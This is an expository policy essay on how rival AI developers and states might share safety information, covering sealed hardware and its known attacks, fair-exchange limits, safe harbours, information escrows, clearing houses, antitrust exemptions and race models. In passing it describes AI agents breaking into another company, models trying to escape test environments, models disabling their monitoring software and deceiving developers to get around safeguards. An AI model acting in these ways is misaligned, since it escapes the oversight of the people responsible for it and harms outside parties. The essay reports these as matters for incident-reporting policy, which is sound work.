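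Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, since two developers could write equally fair programs that don't match. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed programs that simulate one another and cooperate with any program that would cooperate with them. Each simulation could trigger another forever, so the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability *ε*, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. A cheat can exploit this, but if *ε* is 1%, its average gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

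A party that shows its program may also reveal the secrets stored in it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that separately built commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating a program's strategy from its private data. Alternatively, copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a secure box that erases its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it should not. DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that separately trained neural networks may be unable to read one another's commitments unless their developers plan for it, which would require rivals to cooperate on the design before they had any agreement.

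### Language models as mediators

A capable language model in sealed hardware could also mediate between the parties. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes something close to this. The model would read both sides' information, send out only what the rules allow and keep no memory afterwards. Unlike a simple program, it could compare two incident reports and decide whether they describe the same fault.

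A language model mediator, which remains a proposal, could reliably quit as often as its plan requires, but the simple program in Casella and colleagues' experiment already did so. Using a language model also brings new risks, since one side might word its report to manipulate the model, and rivals would have to agree on whose model to use.

### Bad inputs, breaches and broken exchanges

All these procedures compute on whatever the parties supply, so a false test score produces a false answer even if the inputs stay secret. Running the test inside the sealed hardware removes one opportunity to lie, but the developer still chooses which model to submit.

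Sealed hardware also has a history of security failures. Schlegel and Sun mention attacks that infer secrets from a processor's memory timing, its pattern of memory use and the instructions it carries out in advance. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept memory traffic in machines with Intel and AMD processors. They recovered keys used for attestation, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look sealed. The attack requires physical access, which a company or government has to any machine in its own building.

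One remedy is to put the hardware where neither rival controls it. Stephenson and colleagues recommend an additional proof that the machine is in a genuine cloud facility. The parties would then have to trust the people who guard the building, but those people would have to break into the hardware to learn anything, whereas Goethe's lawyer could reveal what he knew just by talking. For a small calculation, such as the threshold comparison, rivals can use secure multi-party computation, which needs no special hardware.

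Mathematics cannot solve the problem of a party that quits early. In the locked-box comparison, developer B reads the answer first and could refuse to pass it on. Richard Cleve's 1986 paper *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* proved that this kind of problem is unavoidable even for a coin toss between two distant parties.

Suppose two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages over *r* rounds. Each party needs a provisional result at every stage in case the other stops replying. Before the first message, these results are unrelated, so they agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so agreement must improve noticeably in at least one round. In that round, a party can stop whenever its own provisional result is favourable, before the other party's result is updated to match. This biases the toss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to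 1/*r* but never disappears.

The same limit applies to exchanging secrets. If two parties could guarantee a fair exchange, they could also toss a perfectly fair coin, which Cleve showed to be impossible. Each would lock up a random 0 or 1, and they would then swap keys and call the result heads if the numbers matched. Neither could see the result before the other, and if one refused to swap, the other could toss its own coin. Fey and Ramsay's proof for direct talks, in which two countries announce random numbers at the same moment, has the same problem unless the countries can punish a country that walks out.

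The limit does not apply to some questions. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell, 2008) gives a fair procedure for several of them, including whether at least one of two answers is "yes". Two developers could therefore check whether at least one of them has crossed a danger threshold, without either being able to learn the result and withhold it from the other. They would need a more complicated method than the boxes.

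To exchange secrets in full, the developers need outside help as well as sealed hardware, because whoever controls the machine can disconnect it after receiving their own half of the deal. Stephenson and colleagues would use a *smart contract*, a program that runs on many independent computers and releases the secret and the payment together. A third party could also hold encrypted copies and step in only if one side quit. With suitable encryption, the third party could leak the secrets only by conspiring with one of the developers.

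## The case for legal protection and clearing houses

A developer may worry more about regulators and plaintiffs, who could lawfully use its report against it, than about spies. Supporters of legal protection would let reports circulate but restrict how they can be used. A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that bars specified uses of reported information against the party that reported it. A *clearing house* is a body that receives reports from many parties and passes on only what its rules allow. Most proposals combine a safe harbour with a clearing house.

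Legal protection works better among companies in one country than between rival states. Congress can forbid American regulators from punishing a developer for reporting a dangerous capability, but it cannot bind the Chinese government.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

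The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme that waived penalties for people who reported such mistakes. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the authority that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA understands aviation but cannot punish pilots. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and it works as follows:

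1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the account and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, which gives the reporter proof of having reported. It then removes the names of people and companies from the account, and removes or blurs dates and other details that could identify them.
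4. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and adds many of the cleaned accounts to a public database.

NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the report itself as evidence for a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

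- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.
- The reporter sent the account to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The first protection also does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of these to accident investigators or the Justice Department without removing the names.

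An AI scheme with the same exclusions would protect a developer whose model tried to escape its test environment and failed. It might not protect one whose model escaped and broke into another company's computers, because that could count as an accident or a crime. This gap is tolerable in aviation because a crash is hard to hide and other investigators examine every serious one, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows its model has attacked someone.

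Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot licences. A report that describes an unusual training method could identify the developer even if it leaves out the developer's name. A clearing house could remove the method too, but rivals might then not be able to tell whether their own models had the same fault.

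### How much should a safe harbour forgive?

If developers could escape punishment just by reporting, they might take less care to prevent accidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can encourage reports without weakening deterrence if it reduces the penalty for those who report by the right amount.

Suppose the fine for an accident is $100 million, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will discover it on its own. Keeping quiet costs the developer $20 million on average. If the fine for a reported accident is just under $20 million, a risk-neutral developer will report it. An accident still costs about as much as before, so the developer has almost as much reason to prevent one. If the regulator waived the whole fine, the developer would also report, but it would have less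 reason to be careful.

Bad publicity can also deter reporting. Suppose the developer would lose another $30 million in sales if the accident became public. The expected cost of staying silent is then 20% of $130 million, or $26 million. A public report would cost the developer $30 million even if the regulator waived the fine, so it would stay silent. If the regulator kept the report confidential, the developer would report as long as the fine was below $26 million. A safe harbour for AI developers may therefore need to offer both leniency and confidentiality.

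The regulator also has to estimate its chance of discovering an unreported accident. For accidents inside a laboratory, that chance may be very low, and the fine for a reported accident would then have to be very low too.

### What American law protects when companies share cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that tell one another or the US government about attacks on computer systems. It covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as a malicious program or the security flaw it exploits, and ways to defend against them.

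| | Aviation reports | Cyber-threat sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives them | NASA | Other companies or the government |
| What is removed | Names and identifying details | Personal information unrelated to the threat |
| Use by regulators | No penalty based on the report, except for accidents and crimes | No enforcement against the sharer's lawful activities, but officials may use the information to write general security rules |
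| Lawsuits | No special bar, but NASA removes the names | Companies cannot be sued for sharing that follows the Act |
| Competition law | No special exemption | Exempts the exchange of threat information, but not price-fixing or dividing up markets |
| Public access | Cleaned accounts in a database | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information, but not over the mistakes they disclose. A company that tells its competitors about a break-in can't be sued for telling them, but its customers can still sue it for losing their data.

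The Act would probably cover a developer's description of the software flaw its escaped agents had exploited. It would be less likely to cover a test result showing that an unreleased model could find such flaws by itself, because the result is evidence of a capability but not yet of a threat to a particular system.

The protection has also been unreliable. Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025 and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

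The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that without the Act "our cyber defenders could go dark". The Chamber represents businesses that benefit from the protection, and its letter gives no figures on how much sharing fell during the lapses. Information companies shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but a lawyer may reasonably advise a client to wait before sharing more.

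### Reports that open only in pairs

Even with a safe harbour, the first laboratory to report a dangerous behaviour in its models may look like the only one with a problem, when another laboratory has seen the same behaviour. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows* (2012). An *information escrow* is an intermediary that holds a report and forwards it only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint that goes to the authorities only if somebody else accuses the same person. The American non-profit Callisto has offered students a system of this kind since 2015.

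Two AI laboratories could use an escrow in the following way:

1. Laboratory A finds that a certain training technique makes its model disable the software that monitors it. It deposits a sealed report with the technique, the behaviour and the supporting logs.
2. The escrow compares this report with any others it holds. If none matches, it tells nobody.
3. Laboratory B later sees the same behaviour and deposits its own report.
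4. The escrow releases both reports to both laboratories at the same moment. They can then work on a fix or warn others together.

Suppose a joint fix is worth $6 million to each laboratory. Admitting the problem costs a laboratory $2 million if the other admits it too, but $10 million if the other does not. Laboratory A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has also seen the behaviour. If A reports openly, and B does the same if it has seen the behaviour, A has an even chance of gaining $4 million or losing $10 million, an average loss of $3 million. A would have to be at least 71% sure that B had the same problem before an open report was worthwhile. With an escrow, A gains $4 million if there is a match and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of $2 million.

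This depends on the escrow keeping unmatched reports secret. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B had seen the behaviour, it would be willing to deposit its report as long as the chance of an unmatched report leaking was below 40%. If A put the chance at 10%, the leak risk would have to be below about 4%. Reports of the most unusual incidents therefore need the strongest protection, because they are the least likely to be matched. More members would make a match more likely. If four other laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of seeing the behaviour and depositing a report, the chance of at least one match would be 59%, compared with 20% for a single partner.

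A dishonest laboratory could deposit vague or invented reports to obtain its rivals' real ones. The escrow could demand logs and try to reproduce the behaviour before releasing anything, but it would need technical staff able to understand the secrets they guard. Laboratories may also describe the same fault in different words, so someone has to judge whether two reports match.

The more serious drawback is delay. If only one laboratory has discovered a danger, its report may stay sealed until the same accident happens elsewhere. A laboratory that would otherwise have warned everyone immediately might also deposit its report and wait. An escrow could release reports of grave and urgent dangers without a match, but laboratories would then be more reluctant to deposit them.

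### Clearing houses for AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a clearing house for discoveries about what models can do. It defines a capability as *dual-use* if it poses a serious risk to security or public safety, though defenders may also be able to use it. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

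A developer, independent researcher or other *finder* would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator within the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to *defenders*, mainly government agencies responsible for particular risks, but also companies that could help. For example, if a developer found that an unreleased model could break into the control systems of power stations, the coordinator could alert the agency responsible for power stations. The agency and the developer could then use the model to find and repair flaws in those systems before criminals had access to a similar model.

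Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues complained repeatedly that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for leaving something out might flood the coordinator with trivial reports. They might also withhold an important report if they were unsure whether the safe harbour covered it.

A coordinator inside the government may also have less of the independence that made NASA acceptable to pilots. Defenders need enough detail to act on a report, and some of them may belong to agencies that have power over the developer. O'Brien and colleagues ask Congress for legal clarity and better infrastructure to encourage reports, but a developer would want to know which officials could use its report to block a release.

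Their proposal built on a reporting duty in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that directs agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearing house, with voluntary participation by AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also asks developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, so developers may see the clearing house and the review as parts of one system of oversight.

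Under the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, member companies share information with one another instead of reporting to a government. Members can use a warning about a vulnerability to protect their own models. The forum has described the agreement's purpose but does not appear to have published its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member may also use a rival's warning to improve its products. A contract can require members to keep shared information confidential, but it cannot stop a court from ordering them to hand over documents, and it does not exempt them from competition law.

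Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan, which does not include government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

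The body could write the rules for incident reports without receiving the reports itself, and the companies have not announced who would see them or how those people could use them. They also have not settled whether the body would test models itself. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people involved want it to supplement the tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs. If it did, its staff might see much more sensitive information than incident reports contain.

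The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. But a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the law requires most brokers to join FINRA. FINRA can also demand a member's records and expel members that break its rules. The planned AI body's enforcement powers are still undefined. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Without a legal duty to join, a developer that disliked the reporting rules could stay out.

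### Confidential to whom?

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required developers of the most capable models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that injure or kill somebody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

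The public cannot obtain these reports under California's open-records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the developers. However, it may send the full reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, though it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not prohibit those recipients from using a report against the developer.

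The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but officials can still use a report to investigate the developer. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act therefore protects developers from the public and competitors more than from regulators.

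GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, argues that these laws also miss important incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet their state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons. According to GovAI, the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved, including the victims.

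GovAI recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious ones. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they did so and that others in the industry learned from it. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

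A pilot scheme seems sensible, because a safe harbour and an independent investigation can work against each other. A developer may hesitate to report a near miss if the report brings investigators into its offices. American aviation partly avoids this problem by having NASA collect confidential reports of near misses while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Federal law bars the board's accident reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs may still obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

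Legislators elsewhere are still deciding how much protection to offer. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require AI companies to report incidents quickly. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the announcement does not mention any limit on how the government may use the reports. But a government review published the same day recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia could copy its existing restrictions on how officials may use some reports of cyberattacks.

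In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make incident reporting a federal duty. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to expand that duty.

Keeping reports secret can also shield wrongdoing. A 2005 US law lets hospitals share reports of medical errors with safety organisations without making them available to patients who sue. Some hospitals used it to withhold incident records that state law already gave patients the right to see. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not do this. An AI law could prevent a similar dispute by protecting only the report that a developer writes for the clearing house, not the test logs and emails behind it. A court could still order the developer to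 produce those records, so the developer could not hide them by attaching them to a report.

### Do rivals need an antitrust exemption?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing safety information is not automatically illegal, but a plaintiff could argue that developers were using the exchange to coordinate prices or release dates. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, so a cautious company might avoid even a harmless exchange.

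Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he points out that airlines already work together on safety.

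The history of cyber-threat sharing gives some support to both legal protection and clearing houses. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress still added an explicit exemption the following year. The announcement made the agencies less likely to sue, but it could not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

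The legal risk also depends on what the developers want to do. Warning a rival that a training technique makes models dangerous probably carries little risk, especially if the warning leaves out prices and release dates. An agreement by all the leading developers to delay their next models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration implies that the companies want protection from competitors.

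Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower measure. According to Claims Journal, their exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Developers could rely on it to tell each other that a certain kind of model had escaped, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to stop training such models.

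As of 1 December, the antitrust exemption was not law, and it was unclear whether the final text of the annual defence bill would include it. On 15 September, Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the exemption was part of the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured it there earlier in the year. But the Senate had failed to open debate on its version in July, when a procedural vote fell short at 50 to 46. Lau and colleagues' account of 1 December describes lawmakers still trying to add provisions to the final bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take office in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

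Opponents of an exemption can point to the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of delaying the introduction of pollution-control technology through an agreement to share it. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed, at regular technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

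In both cases, the alleged harm came from agreements about how quickly or how well to use the technology, not from sharing it. An exemption could therefore cover warnings and fixes but exclude agreements on when to adopt them. A clearing house could also remove commercial details from reports and keep records for competition authorities to inspect.

The clearing house would also have to decide whether smaller developers could join. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest ones. If only three companies learned that a training technique was dangerous, they would gain an advantage over everyone else, and a smaller developer might repeat the accident.

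## The case for leaving rivals uninformed

Information disclosed to a rival may do harm even if mediators, sealed hardware and safe harbours keep it from being used against the party that disclosed it. Two developers that learn they are almost level may both cut their safety tests short to get ahead, although each would have been more careful if it had known less. Even a perfect disclosure scheme would then make an accident more likely, and the accident would harm the discloser along with everyone else.

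### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

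A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. The teams' choices depend on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any capability, even its own.** Each team expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2, but it also adds a risk of *ε* in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, and bigger cuts lose more than they gain, so both teams choose complete safety.
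- **Each knows only its own capability.** A team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Strong teams can afford to be careful because they will probably win.
- **Everyone knows both capabilities.** The leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes more dangerous and an uneven one becomes safer. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.6, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%. But if the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.4, the same knowledge reduces the risk from 30% to zero, because the leader can see that it is far enough ahead to take full precautions.

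The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average risk over all possible capabilities:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When teams know one another's capabilities, the winner takes large risks if the top two are close. If capabilities vary widely, the top two are more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, revealing capabilities raises the risk only if *µ* is above about 1.7. With five bitter rivals and *µ* = 2, revealing them makes almost no difference, because the race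 is already so dangerous.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model, but no disclosure policy can restore it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so in practice the choice is between each developer knowing only its own capabilities and all of them knowing each other's too.

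### When the leader can still lose

In that model the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology under the same three information conditions. A state whose score exceeds the other's by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where e is about 2.718 and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6, and more than 99% if *m* is 50. The earlier model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

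Whether disclosure makes a race safer can depend on decisiveness (*m*). In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when *m* is below 6. Luck matters more when *m* is low, so cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances in a close race. Two states that know they are level therefore become much more careful as *m* falls, while states that know only their own capability become more careful gradually. It is still at least as safe for states not to know even their own capability as for each to know only its own.

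The result of Armstrong and colleagues therefore holds only for bitter rivals in a race that a small lead would settle. A government would have to estimate *m* to know whether the result applied to it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that *m* is hard to measure. They suggest using researchers' confidence about the path ahead as a guide. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it put speed ahead of safety.

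This suggests that rivals should be open early in their research and secretive near the end. That is awkward for anyone designing a disclosure scheme, because governments will probably most want to know about a rival's progress when a breakthrough looks close.

### Ignorance can also cause haste

Fearon argues that uncertainty can lead to war. Similarly, a developer that is uncertain about its rival's progress may overestimate it and rush for no reason. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

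Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented the rush. But the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

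Two of their other cases favour silence. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. The comparison is weak evidence for secrecy, though, because South Africa's neighbours were far less able to respond than the United States was. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and four cases are too few to test it.

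A large known gap may not calm a race either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and co-authors found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. In that case, a state that is far behind may gamble because it has no safer way to win.

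### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

Businesses sometimes tell competitors about their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several motives from earlier research, including showing strength and persuading cautious competitors to give up.

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for stopping its research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper from GovAI, models two states that accumulate AI discoveries until one makes a breakthrough that transforms its power. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

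The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

In one example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, because it might win. If it is three behind, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a middle range exists under four conditions:

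- Discoveries are frequent.
- Ordinary discoveries are worth enough to keep a distant laggard in the race, but not so much that both sides would rather race whatever the gap.
- Each discovery has only a small chance of being the decisive one.
- A great deal depends on reaching the breakthrough first.

The last condition is needed even though high stakes usually make rivals fiercer. If the loss from coming second is a quarter as large in the same example, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a rival far behind gives up without a deal.

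Sharing technology can keep a laggard from racing when cash payments would fail. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before then. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

In some cases, the deal works even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. A version with transfers on a fixed schedule can work even if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. But each side needs a rough idea of the gap between them to know whether the deal is worth making, so disclosing nothing would rule out some deals that could prevent a race.

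Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1967 and 1968, several states that could build a bomb insisted on this access before accepting the treaty. However, some studies find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also separated an existing technology from its peaceful uses, whereas every AI discovery in the model could be the one that completes the breakthrough.

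### Do the assumptions fit 2026?

The case for silence is strongest if the race has one winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a developer's agents can do damage even if that developer has not won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made safety depend on the loser's precautions as well, their simulated races became more dangerous whether or not capabilities were public, because each state received less of the benefit of its own caution.

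The advantage of winning the race is also uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats it as a variable, so coming second can be almost as good as winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a country would keep its lead, since rivals might steal its model's weights, and argues that fast, careless development makes it more likely that no human group stays in control. If developers believe this, they have less reason to fear a rival's success. In the two-team model, this lowers *e* and makes disclosure more attractive.

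Governments may be harder to persuade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The original model may therefore fit the United States and China better than it fits two American companies.

The assumption that each team chooses its safety level once is less realistic for companies and states, since developers release models every few months and can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't.

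This threat is weaker if rivals see a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, because the firm can build a lead in secret. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short. Firms race anyway when the danger is small, and they can restrain themselves despite any delay when it is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh connect this to September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Developers that want such a slowdown to last have a strong reason to disclose what they are testing internally.

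More transparency can do harm in a repeated game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but are unsure whether their rival is rational enough to do the same. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

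Both models that favour secrecy also fix each side's capability before the race begins. In practice, a rival can become more capable by copying what a disclosure reveals, which is a further argument for silence. But fixing capability also excludes a possible argument for disclosure, which is that a leader could offer to share its discoveries.

### A rival's position and a shared danger

These arguments for silence concern disclosures of a developer's *relative position*, or how far ahead or behind it is. A developer may instead disclose a *shared risk*, such as evidence that a common training technique makes models disable the software that monitors them. Rivals who learn a developer's relative position can judge how much they would gain by hurrying, while those who learn of a shared risk can see what harm might result.

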